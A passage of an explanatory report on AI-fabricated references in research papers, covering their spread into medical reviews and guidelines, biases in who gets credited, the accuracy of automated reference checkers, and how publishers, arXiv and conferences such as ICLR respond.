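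### Will future models learn the fakes?

Language models train on open-access papers that contain invented references, and Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these references. There is little sign of this so far. The models in Topaz's test rarely repeated published fabrications.

That is unsurprising, because most invented references appear only once in the training text. Some may also be too recent to be in the older models' training text. The risk is greater for an invented reference with dozens of citations, such as the one credited to Williamson.

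A model could also learn the claim that an invented reference is cited to support, which would do more damage than learning the reference itself. But authors attach invented references to true statements as well as false ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Reviews, guidelines and patients

In medicine, more steps separate a reference from its consequences. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes how clinical trials cite earlier studies, systematic reviews combine the trials, guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors and nurses follow the guidelines. Topaz told Bove that if a fictional study is at the bottom, "the whole structure inherits it". Review articles also contain more fabricated references per paper than other articles do, which adds to the worry.

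A properly conducted systematic review has some protection against invented trials, because the reviewers extract each study's results from its full text, which they can't obtain if the study doesn't exist. An invented trial could get into the calculations only if somebody took its results from another paper's description or let an AI supply them. If that trial carried 10% of the weight in the combined result and reported a benefit 20 percentage points larger than the other trials, the combined benefit would rise by 2 points.

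A fabricated reference is more likely to affect a guideline indirectly. The guideline cites a real article for a claim, and the article's only support for that claim is the fabricated reference. Guideline writers would discover this only by checking the article's own references.

Topaz says that fabricated references have already entered this chain. One paper in his audit had 18 of them, and he told Columbia Nursing that other papers cite some of these and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care. In MedPage Today's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026), he adds that his team's further analysis is finding fabricated references in clinical guidelines. He names no review or guideline in either place. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, he warns that a doctor "could be making decisions around treatment based on studies that never existed",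 which is a possibility rather than a reported case.

None of these accounts documents a changed recommendation or a patient who received the wrong treatment. Finding an invented reference in a guideline would not be enough to show either, since the recommendation might have plenty of other support. One would have to check whether the recommendation still stood without the reference.

Topaz also told Bove that the reviews that some guidelines rely on include articles from paper mills. This danger differs from that of fabricated references because a paper-mill article exists, so reviewers can find it and copy its invented data in good faith.

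Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports a trial in which well-written abstracts persuaded acute-care physicians to act on fabricated findings. The trial is better evidence about the danger of AI-written summaries than about the danger of fabricated references, because an abstract describes results and can persuade by itself, whereas a reference usually gives only a title.

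Invented references have reached documents meant for policy makers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* mentions the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report, whose fabricated citations were discovered only after publication, and a report for the Australian government for which the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund A$98,000. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends. Reports like these can influence health policy, but they aren't treatment guidelines for doctors.

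### Who gets the credit?

Citations count in hiring and promotion, so it matters who gets credit from invented references. Zhao and colleagues tried to match the author names in hallucinated arXiv references to real researchers' profiles. These names were 22.2% less likely to have a match than names in other references, so some of the credit goes to people who don't exist.

Hallucinated references tend to credit researchers who are already widely published and cited. These researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in real references from the same field and month. The share with male names was also 6.4 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 7.6%, which implies about 91%, compared with about 84% for real references. Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive.

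Models would produce this pattern because they are more likely to generate names that appear often in their training text. The matching method might exaggerate it. Zhao's team accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work, and a researcher with hundreds of papers is more likely to have written something close. The comparison with real references corrects for this only if the real references went through the same filter.

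Hallucinated references are too rare to change many careers by themselves. But the real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors more than the references in similar papers did. If chatbots suggested many of those real references too, they could shift far more credit through them than through invented ones.

Being credited with a non-existent paper does a researcher little good. Williamson had to investigate the one credited to him, and Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, found his name on a hallucinated reference in a Springer Nature journal.

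### Can a paper survive a fake reference?

The dental paper that miscited Guillaume Cabanac was about using ChatGPT to estimate dental practices' carbon emissions. Its co-author Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the corrupted reference did not affect the conclusions. He is very probably right, because an estimate of emissions is unlikely to depend on the work of a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers. Duane also said that he and his co-authors had independently verified the references ChatGPT suggested, but they missed at least one bad one.

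Cabanac thinks a paper with hallucinated references does not belong in the literature and compares it to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". Taken literally, the comparison is too strong, because the harm depends on what the reference supports. An invented reference in an introduction may support something everybody in the field knows, while one in a review can change the review's result. David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, makes a similar distinction.

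A fabricated reference suggests that nobody checked the rest of the paper carefully, and there is some evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts.

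Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, and some have won conference awards. One fabricated reference is a good reason to read the rest of a paper more carefully, but it is weak evidence that the paper's conclusions are wrong.

### Real works cited for what they don't say

Mohammad Hosseini considers faulty AI-generated references to real works a bigger problem than invented references, and he says that nobody can yet detect such faulty references reliably. In an interview with Retraction Watch, he called Topaz's audit "low-hanging fruit". Zhao and colleagues agree that citing real works for claims they don't make is more common than citing invented works, but they did not measure how often it happens.

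Older research supports them on the numbers. The meta-analysis by Baethge and Jergas found that 8.0% of quotations in medical papers seriously misrepresented their source. Zhao estimates that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are hallucinated, so serious misuse of real works is about 30 times as common. At these rates, a medical article that makes one claim from each of its 40 references would seriously misrepresent about three of them, and nine such articles would together contain about one invented reference.

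This comparison doesn't show that AI has made the misuse of real works worse. The 8.0% mostly reflects human error, and the overall error rate has hardly changed since the 1980s. But there are reasons to expect AI to add to this misuse. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers. Tay points out that academic search tools, which almost never invent works, can still misstate what a real work found.

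Better search tools could reduce the number of fabricated references without reducing the number of unsupported claims, because a model that would once have invented a source for a false claim may now cite the closest real paper.

A reader can expose most invented works with a few searches, but has to read and understand a real paper to discover that it doesn't support the claim it's cited for. Few readers or editors have time to do that for 40 references.

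## How accurate are automated reference checkers?

In tests on references from real papers, the best automated checkers caught 80% to 95% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 2% to 5% of the genuine ones. Genuine references outnumber fabricated ones by hundreds to one in published papers, so most of the references that a checker flags are real. Editors can use a checker to narrow down which references to examine, but a person still has to verify the ones it flags.

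### Why genuine references fail to match

Automated checkers often make mistakes because they misread references in PDFs, where entries run across columns and pages in dozens of styles. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, found that software with fixed rules extracted author lists with 85.6% accuracy, which rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the text. They also found that Hallucinator, a free checker, wrongly flagged 3% of genuine references when it received them as structured entries, and 17% when it had to read the same references from a PDF.

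Most checkers then search by title. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, explain that authors often shorten names and journal titles and leave out DOIs, but usually give the work's title in full. A common measure of how similar two titles are is

similarity = 1 − d/L,

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other and L is the length of the longer title. HalluCiteChecker, a free tool, accepts a similarity of 0.9, so a 60-character title can differ by six characters. An invented title that has "fast" where a real one has "deep" would pass, while a real title that the citing author had translated would fail. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, met this problem in 2026. ICLR, as researchers call it, reports that its checker flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated.

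Databases also have gaps. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) reports that Crossref covers more than 140 million works but may lack preprints, older publications and regional journals. Semantic Scholar is strongest in computer science and biomedicine, and OpenAlex is broader but its metadata varies in quality. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) notes that new papers take time to appear in any of them. Books, reports and web pages are a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues examined unmatched references by hand and found that the most common explanations were a non-academic source and a badly extracted title.

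Even when a checker finds the right work in a database, it will flag correct references if it counts every difference from the record as an error. *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) notes that databases omit details and that the preprint and published versions of a paper may have different years.

Searching several databases helps only if the checker combines the results sensibly. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that language models with search tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Suppose each of three databases lacks 5% of real works and the gaps are independent. A checker that flags a reference when any database lacks it will wrongly flag 14% of genuine references (1 − 0.95³), while one that requires all three to lack it will wrongly flag about 0.01%. In practice the gaps overlap, because an obscure regional journal is likely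 to be missing from all three. The second figure is therefore too low, but the second rule still wrongly flags far fewer genuine references than the first.

Language models without search often treat unfamiliar papers as fake. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of genuine references in the main HALLMARK test, which mostly uses papers from 2021 to 2023. For papers from 2024 and 2025, it wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references.

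### Why most flags are wrong

If a publisher checks 100,000 references and 0.2% are fabricated, slightly below Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central, there are 200 fabricated references and 99,800 genuine ones. A checker that catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones will raise 190 correct flags and 998 false alarms. Its precision is 190 out of 1,188, or 16%.

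In general,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of references that are fabricated, r is the checker's recall and f is the share of genuine references that it wrongly flags. With a recall of 95%, precision varies enormously:

| Share of references that are fabricated | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (roughly, published medical papers) | 66% | 16% | 4% |
| 2% (roughly, SSRN preprints) | 95% | 66% | 28% |
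| 20% (GPT-4o's output in the Deakin experiment) | 99.6% | 96% | 83% |

A checker can therefore look accurate on chatbot output and inaccurate on published papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a program that checked references written by chatbots. A second check of 75 references the program had classed as hallucinated found that 8 were real, so about 89% of those verdicts were right. In published computing-education papers, by contrast, *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references, or 6%. The two studies used different software, but the formula predicts this kind of gap even for a single checker.

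Reducing wrong flags matters more than raising recall. In the example of 100,000 references, halving the rate of wrong flags would remove 499 of them, while raising recall from 95% to 100% would add ten correct flags.

### Tests on real references

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, compared several checkers on 3,356 references from real papers and other scholarly sources. The researchers, from the University of Notre Dame and Lehigh University, verified the references by hand and judged 467 to be fake and 2,889 genuine. They also built one of the checkers in the test. In October 2026, Tong and colleagues used the same references to test their own system, CiteAnchor, with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column applies each checker's error rates to a collection in which 0.2% of references are fake:

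| Checker | Fakes caught, of 467 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 2,889 | Precision if 0.2% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) | 0.3% |
| GPTZero | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 349 (75%) | 756 (26%) | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) | 1.0% |
| CiteAudit, as published | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) | 3.6% |
| CiteAudit with GPT-5.6 Luna | 361 (77%) | 120 (4%) | 3.6% |
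| GPT-5.6 Luna without search | 120 (26%) | 54 (2%) | 2.7% |
| CiteAnchor with GPT-5.6 Luna | 378 (81%) | 54 (2%) | 8.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught three times as many fake references when it used CiteAnchor's searches and step-by-step comparisons as it did alone, with the same number of false alarms. The search results account for only part of this gain. When Tong and colleagues gave the model the same search results but asked for a single overall judgement, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 19.8 points. None of these tests includes the GPT-6 models or Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may do better.

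"Fake" has a broader meaning in this test than "fabricated". Tong and colleagues reviewed 423 of the 467 and could trace 252, or 60%, to a unique real work. Most of these had only the authors wrong, so they are metadata errors under this report's definitions. The test therefore doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 catches references to works that don't exist. It may also understate how useful the checkers are to an editor who wants to find wrong authors too, because such errors are much more common than 0.2%.

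The chatbots' results also varied widely between tests. Shi and colleagues ran a second test, using clean database records as the genuine references and deliberately altered records as the fakes. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged almost half of the genuine references in the first test but none of the 3,586 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse in the second test, wrongly flagging 94% of the clean records, so cleaner data alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Shi and colleagues found that chatbots did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the variation.

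A developer's result for its own system also deserves some caution. In an earlier version of the CiteAudit paper, the system caught all 467 fakes and wrongly flagged 100 genuine references, according to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*. The revised paper reports 444 fakes caught and 149 genuine references wrongly flagged.

### Tests on altered references

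Most other tests use altered versions of real references, which gives researchers a large supply of fakes with known faults. HALLMARK contains 2,526 entries with 14 kinds of fault. Among twelve language models without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged the fewest genuine references (5%) but caught fewer than half of the fakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70%. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of references were fake, about 16% of those Gemini flagged would be fake, the highest share for any independent checker. If 0.2% were fake, that share would fall to about 2%.

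The models most often missed swapped author lists and slightly altered titles. Rewording the instructions changed a model's rate of wrong flags by 10 to 37 percentage points. Even with the same instructions, the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September, so a journal that relies on a hosted chatbot would have to keep retesting it.

The best result came from a two-stage system in which ordinary software settled the clear cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined the rest. It caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine references. However, the team developed the software alongside the test and treats this result as an upper limit.

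A simple verdict of real or fake hides differences that matter to an editor. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, use three levels instead:

- *Exact* means that the work exists and the details are right.
- *Minor* means that the work exists but some details are wrong.
- *Major* means that no sufficiently similar work turns up.

CiteCheck retrieves the closest real publication, has a language model score the match from 0 to 10, and converts the score into one of these levels. Its accuracy was 88.9% on a test set drawn from 982 physics references, of which the team had altered about two-thirds. The test conditions were favourable because 85% of the original references led to arXiv, which is easy to search. Old books and regional journals would be much harder to check.

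*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) instead sorts unmatched references by probable cause. It classifies a reference as a broken link if the DOI does not work, as a reading error if the closest record is at least 25% similar, and as invented if no record is that close. The 25% rule could misclassify Frankenstein references as reading errors, because they usually resemble the works they came from.

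Some tests contain no genuine references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) evaluates a checker on the 100 faulty references that GPTZero published from NeurIPS papers. Li and colleagues similarly ran their system, CiteTracer, on 807 references from rejected ICLR submissions, and it classified 796 as hallucinated. These tests measure only recall, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

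### GPTZero at ICLR

GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for manual checking, according to Naddaf and Quill. The programme chairs told them that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. Checking 9,000 references at five minutes each would take 750 hours.

Only 1.3% of the references were flagged, far fewer than the benchmark results would suggest. GPTZero wrongly flagged 47% of genuine references in CiteAudit's test and 37% (372 of 1,001) in a test by Li and colleagues. Even the lower rate would have produced more than 250,000 flags at ICLR. GPTZero's tool marks any reference that it cannot find online, so the company may have filtered the results before passing them on, while the benchmark teams probably treated every mark as a judgment that the reference was fake. Both teams also built competing systems.

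*GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* says that GPTZero's tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but gives no test to support this. The two benchmarks measured its recall at 72% and 67%. The company acknowledges that the tool produces more false positives than false negatives. In an early scan of 300 ICLR submissions, it flagged 90 and confirmed a hallucinated reference in 50 of them.

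In the later screening, precision depends heavily on whether one counts manuscripts or references. Li and colleagues collected 807 references from 647 submissions that the chairs had rejected for fabricated references. If these submissions were among the roughly 1,000 flagged manuscripts, about 65% of the flagged manuscripts were confirmed to contain fabricated references, but only 9% of the 9,000 flagged references were confirmed as fabricated. The 9% is a minimum, because one confirmed fabrication was enough to reject a paper and the chairs had no need to list the others.

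### What *Nature*'s check says about Veracity

*Nature*'s reporters also confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool, Veracity, had ranked as most suspicious. Veracity's precision per reference, meaning the share of flagged references that were invalid, could be much lower than 65%. For example, if each of the 100 publications had ten flagged references and only one was invalid in each of the 65, then 65 of the 1,000 flags were right, or 6.5%. If all ten were invalid in each of the 65, the figure would be 65%. *Nature* did not publish the counts needed to calculate the actual precision.

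The 65% figure isn't Veracity's recall either, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so publications. If 50 more publications with invalid references were further down the list, the top 100 contained 57% of the affected publications (65 of 115). Even that percentage would reflect the cut-off at 100 rather than the tool's ability to recognise an invalid reference.

The ranking is still much better than picking publications at random. But none of the benchmarks described here includes Veracity, so its error rates can't be compared with those of other checkers.

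### Free tools

Authors can check their own references without paying. CheckIfExist runs in a browser and accepts single references or whole lists. It searches Crossref first and consults Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex if the match is weak or a detail looks wrong. If the title matches but the authors do not, it computes

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score).

The beige-fat paper listed under another team's names would therefore score at most 50 out of 100, before further deductions for the wrong authors. Abbonato reports no accuracy test, but Badalova and Mayr included CheckIfExist in their comparison of five free tools:

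| Tool | Main sources | Problem references caught, of 33 | Genuine references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five databases, plus web search for suspicious cases | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | Nine or more databases and services | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Stored copies of ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 18 | 20 |

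The 104 references came from three documents, one of which supplied 65, so a single awkward reference style could have affected the results a lot. The ranking of the tools is less reliable than the finding that all five raise many false alarms.

HalluCiteChecker works offline on an ordinary laptop, which suits reviewers who must not upload confidential manuscripts. But its built-in databases mainly cover computing and fields that use arXiv, so it would flag most of a historian's references unless the user added other sources.

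Guillaume Cabanac helped the French research agency CNRS develop bibCheck, which tests whether a reference matches an existing work or a retracted one. The tool is free for CNRS scientists. CiteAudit's web version lets anyone with an account check 500 references a day, according to The Decoder.

False alarms are a minor nuisance for authors, because someone who has read a flagged paper can dismiss the warning in seconds, while an editor has to search for the paper.

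### Does the source support the claim?

CiteVerify, made by FirstPrinciples, which also makes CiteCheck, is designed to do the harder task of checking whether a work supports the sentence that cites it. It first compares the claim with the cited paper's abstract and retrieves the full text if the abstract is not enough. It then classifies the paper as supporting the claim, contradicting it or providing insufficient evidence.

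Sadeghi and Khajavi, in *Lab Notes*, describe a trial of CiteVerify on 46 physics reports written by an AI system. CiteVerify found contradictions in about 2% of the 3,293 pairs of claims and citations from one version of the system, and in about 2% of the 4,611 from another. Many of the faults were subtle, such as a paper supporting a narrower statement than the report made, or giving a numerical limit that the report said was missing. Sadeghi and Khajavi don't compare CiteVerify's verdicts with human judgements, so the trial doesn't show how often it was right.

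The base-rate problem is milder when checking for misquotations because they are more common than invented works. Baethge and Jergas estimated a serious misquotation rate of 8.0% in medical papers. At that rate, a checker that caught 95% of serious misquotations and wrongly flagged 10% of sound citations would have a precision of 45%. A checker for invented works with the same error rates would have a precision of about 2%.

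## What do publishers, preprint servers and conferences do about them?

Most large publishers now check references before publication, but their response to a failed check ranges from a query to rejection. The preprint server arXiv goes further and bans authors for a year. Publishers usually take no action after publication. By February 2026, they had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which Topaz's team found fabricated references.

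### What happens to a bad submission

The five publishers in *Nature*'s sample gave Naddaf and Quill different accounts of how they respond to a hallucinated reference in a submission:

| Publisher | Stated response |
|---|---|
| Elsevier | None given, beyond the statement that it checks references |
| Sage | May turn the manuscript down, or let the authors revise it if the conclusions still hold and nothing points to wider misconduct |
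| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Same as Sage |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify "minor issues" |

A Taylor & Francis spokesperson told Retraction Watch in May that when a manuscript has faulty references, the publisher returns it to the author. The publisher usually rejects the manuscript if those references are "more than a small proportion" of the list or seriously weaken the manuscript. The spokesperson did not define a small proportion.

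The outcome for a manuscript with invented references depends heavily on the publisher. In a typical case, two of 40 references are invented. Springer Nature would withdraw the manuscript, Taylor & Francis would probably send it back for correction, and Wiley might or might not consider the problem minor.

An author whose manuscript is sent back can satisfy the editor by replacing the invented reference with any real paper on the topic, even if that paper does not support the claim. The fault is then harder to find, because the new reference will pass any check that the cited work exists.

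Individual editors can be much stricter than their publisher. One editor, Alison Johnston, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions to the *Review of International Political Economy* in January 2026 over fake references, and she bars the authors from resubmitting the work to the journal. Taylor & Francis publishes that journal, so whether an author gets to revise a paper with fake references may depend on which of the company's journals received it.

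Outside the big five, Frontiers runs its own AI tool on submissions, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of them. The tool also looks for references to retracted or irrelevant work. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the *Science* journals told the news site STAT that the journals already used automated checks and had found no fabricated references in their published papers. Spokespeople for *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said that they also had tools to check for them. PLOS was still exploring its options in May.

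Conferences have less room to negotiate because they decide on thousands of papers at once. The programme chairs of ICLR 2026 rejected every submission in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. They declined to tell Naddaf and Quill how many they had rejected, but it was at least 647, the number of rejected papers from which the CiteTracer team later collected references.

### arXiv's one-year ban

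arXiv bars authors from posting for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" (quoted by 404 Media) that they submitted a language model's output without checking it. After that, a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept their work before they can post it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer-science section, announced these penalties on 14 May 2026 in a thread on X. His examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

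The Next Web calls this the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for AI-generated slop. But Tay points out that Dietterich announced it on social media rather than on a formal arXiv page, which leaves some doubt about the exact terms.

ArXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder second stage than Dietterich did (CERN Courier, 2026). Suspended authors can request reinstatement after the year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only "in a number of cases", depending on the offence. Three such papers are typically enough to end the restriction. Under Dietterich's version, an author might never again be able to post work before peer review, which is the main reason for using a preprint server.

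Both men describe the ban as enforcing existing duties. Dietterich told *Nature* that arXiv had punished breaches of its code of conduct before but had no standard sanctions for misuse of AI. He said it was publicising the new sanctions as a deterrent. Moderators will consider appeals.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all the authors of a paper jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson makes an exception for scientific collaborations with thousands of members, where arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration. Someone in an ordinary team of five has no such protection, and could lose a year of preprints over a reference that a colleague added the night before the deadline.

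The server has good reason to want a deterrent. Submissions have doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reports that authors posted 40,000 preprints in September, up from about 30,000 a month between March and July. Nearly 300 volunteer moderators process about 1,000 manuscripts a day, and in October almost 4,000 were waiting for release.

arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, and since 1 October it has limited every author to two submissions a month. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out that co-authors can get round the limit by taking turns to submit.

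### Will the ban work?

Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, argues that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich answered in *Nature* that this doesn't oblige arXiv to host it. He is right, but in saying so he concedes that the ban may move bad references to another platform without reducing their number. The same may happen when a journal rejects a manuscript.

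The ban's effect depends largely on how many people are responsible for hallucinated references. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, has "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce a large share of the slop. A few hundred bans could remove many hallucinated references if the same few people produce them, but if thousands of authors each made one mistake, the ban has to work mainly by deterring others from submitting unchecked references. In Zhao's data, hallucinated references are thinly spread across papers, which fits the second possibility better, but the team did not count repeat offenders.

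A ban also deters people only if they expect arXiv to catch them. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). In a reply to Dietterich's thread, one researcher complained sarcastically about the response he got when he reported a paper with hallucinated references to arXiv months earlier. Dietterich asked whether he had filed a code-of-conduct complaint.

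### How much gets through

Zhao and colleagues estimate that, before these penalties, 78.8% of non-existent references passed moderation and appeared on arXiv. Their data end in August 2025, so the figure is a baseline for judging the ban and can't show whether it works.

The moderators still did better than chance. Hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. If that ratio and the 78.8% cover the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the hallucinated ones.

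Journals were not much better at removing hallucinated references from the papers they published. Zhao's team took 2,241 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv that had unmatched references and traced them to their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained after peer review, editing and copy-editing.

Grounded AI's chief executive claims that its tool flags ten times as many problematic references in submissions as in published papers. The bioRxiv figure covers only papers that a journal accepted, and it shows that their references were rarely repaired. Most of any tenfold drop in invented references would therefore have to come from editors rejecting manuscripts.

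The comparison isn't exact, because Grounded AI's claim includes wrong details in references to real works. The bioRxiv papers also went through review before August 2025, at a time when few journals screened references automatically. Repeating the test on papers from late 2026 would show whether the new screening has made a difference.

### After publication

When Topaz's team checked in February 2026, publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers in its audit, leaving about 2,765 (98.4%) without a correction or retraction.

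Indifference is only one possible reason. Publishers may not have known about most of these papers, because the audit was still unpublished and a typical paper had only one or two fabricated references. Many of the papers were also only a few months old, and retractions often take longer than that:

| Publication | Published | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Article on fertility in Hong Kong, *China Population and Development Studies* | October 2025 | 15 December 2025 |
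| Article on biased algorithms, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | September 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Editorial on academic freedom, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | May 2026 | 12 November 2026 |

李 and 梅 describe the first three cases. A doctoral student and a professor at the University of Hong Kong wrote the Hong Kong article, and AI had invented some of its references. The professor asked the journal to retract it, which probably explains why the retraction was quick. He also resigned as associate dean, and the university said it would deal with the student under its disciplinary rules.

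An American high-school student wrote the *Journal of Medical Ethics* article, and had used AI to find and understand sources but had not checked them. The journal also found evidence that somebody had manipulated the peer review, but it refused to give details.

The references in the *PNAS* commentary had been formatted with Microsoft Copilot. Editors noticed some they could not verify, and most of the dozen or more works on the list turned out to be untraceable. The commentary also included an AI-generated figure, which broke the journal's rules.

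All three articles were retracted, although their authors were not equally to blame. These cases don't show that retraction is the standard response to an invented reference. Two of the three had another serious fault, so only the Hong Kong article was retracted for its references alone. Retractions also make news, while nobody reports on the thousands of papers left unchanged.

A paper published in November 2025 in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, a Springer Nature title, made news because it credits a non-existent *Nature* article to a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The paper criticises websites where readers comment on published papers. Readers on one of those sites, PubPeer, soon listed five references that did not seem to exist and three with wrong DOIs or links. Given the news coverage, the publisher very likely knows about the problem. But the journal had still not updated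 the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

Springer Nature has acted in worse cases. Tay mentions a machine-learning book that the publisher retracted after failing to verify 25 of its 46 references, and the article on bowel surgery in which 12 of 14 references did not exist. The dental paper that miscited Guillaume Cabanac was corrected within about two months of his report. The *DARU* paper lies between these cases, so it is harder to deal with than a single bad reference or a mostly invented list.

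### Who finds the published cases?

Fabricated references in published work mostly come to light when a reader happens to find one. This relies on volunteers to report their colleagues, so it will miss many. In September 2026 an ecologist looked up a study on rewilding cited in a 2024 book and could not find it. Wiley is now investigating the chapter that cited it. The ecologist asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026).

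A few people search more methodically. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist, uses software to search reference lists from Crossref for mismatched details. He told Naddaf and Quill that he had checked by hand more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs and reported them on PubPeer.

Researchers credited with works they never wrote could also help if someone told them about the false references. In March, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson and others to tell them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) treats the email as unusual enough to report.

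The publications that *Nature*'s reporters flagged should have been easier to deal with, because someone had already found them. All five publishers promised in April to investigate them, but without a published list, outsiders can't follow what happened next. Springer Nature published both the Hong Kong article and the *DARU* paper in 2025, and either could have been in the sample, but only people with the list know whether they were. Each publisher could show its progress without naming anyone by stating how many flagged publications it had corrected, retracted or cleared.

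### Is it misconduct?

How a publisher should respond depends partly on whether an invented reference is misconduct, and specialists disagree about that.

Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, take the strictest position. In a commentary published alongside Topaz's audit, they argue that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper, and that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They hope this will make other authors check more carefully. 李 and 梅 add that Bauchner regards inventing references as misconduct.

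In a March 2026 paper, which Naddaf and Quill summarise, David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini suggest treating references to non-existent works as misconduct in reviews and bibliometric studies if the references are data that directly support the findings. Inventing a trial in a review of 20 trials amounts to fabricating data, because the trials are the review's data, but inventing a reference in the introduction to a laboratory study does not. Hosseini still wants a public correction in every case, even if the findings stand and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

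Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated references, and considers many of the other cases honest mistakes. Renee Hoch of PLOS says that misconduct requires intent, and that universities and other institutions, not journals, have to rule on it. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report replied that failing to confirm that one's sources exist "borders on reckless behavior". The US federal definition of research misconduct lends this point some support, because it covers reckless as well as deliberate fabrication, though it excludes honest error.

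### A test case: the formatting tool

The *PNAS* commentary is a good test of these positions because its authors seem to have started with real sources. They had a list of PubMed identifiers and asked Copilot to turn each one into a full reference. Reference-management software does this reliably by looking up the record. A language model that doesn't look up the record has only the identifier, which contains no information about the authors or title, so it makes them up.

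Under the rule Bauchner and Rivara propose, the journal should retract the commentary, as *PNAS* did. The rule is simple and treats everyone alike. But it removes an argument that may have been sound, even though the authors could have restored the right references from their original list of numbers.

Resnik and Hosseini would probably not call this misconduct, since a commentary's references aren't data. Their rule gives a stranger result if the same accident happens to a systematic review. Suppose the reviewers read 20 real trials, copied the results correctly, and then let a chatbot scramble the reference list. The published references appear to be the review's data but point to trials that don't exist, so the data look fabricated even though every number came from a real study. To be fair, the rule would have to apply to the studies the reviewers actually used, and an editor can't identify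 those from the printed list.

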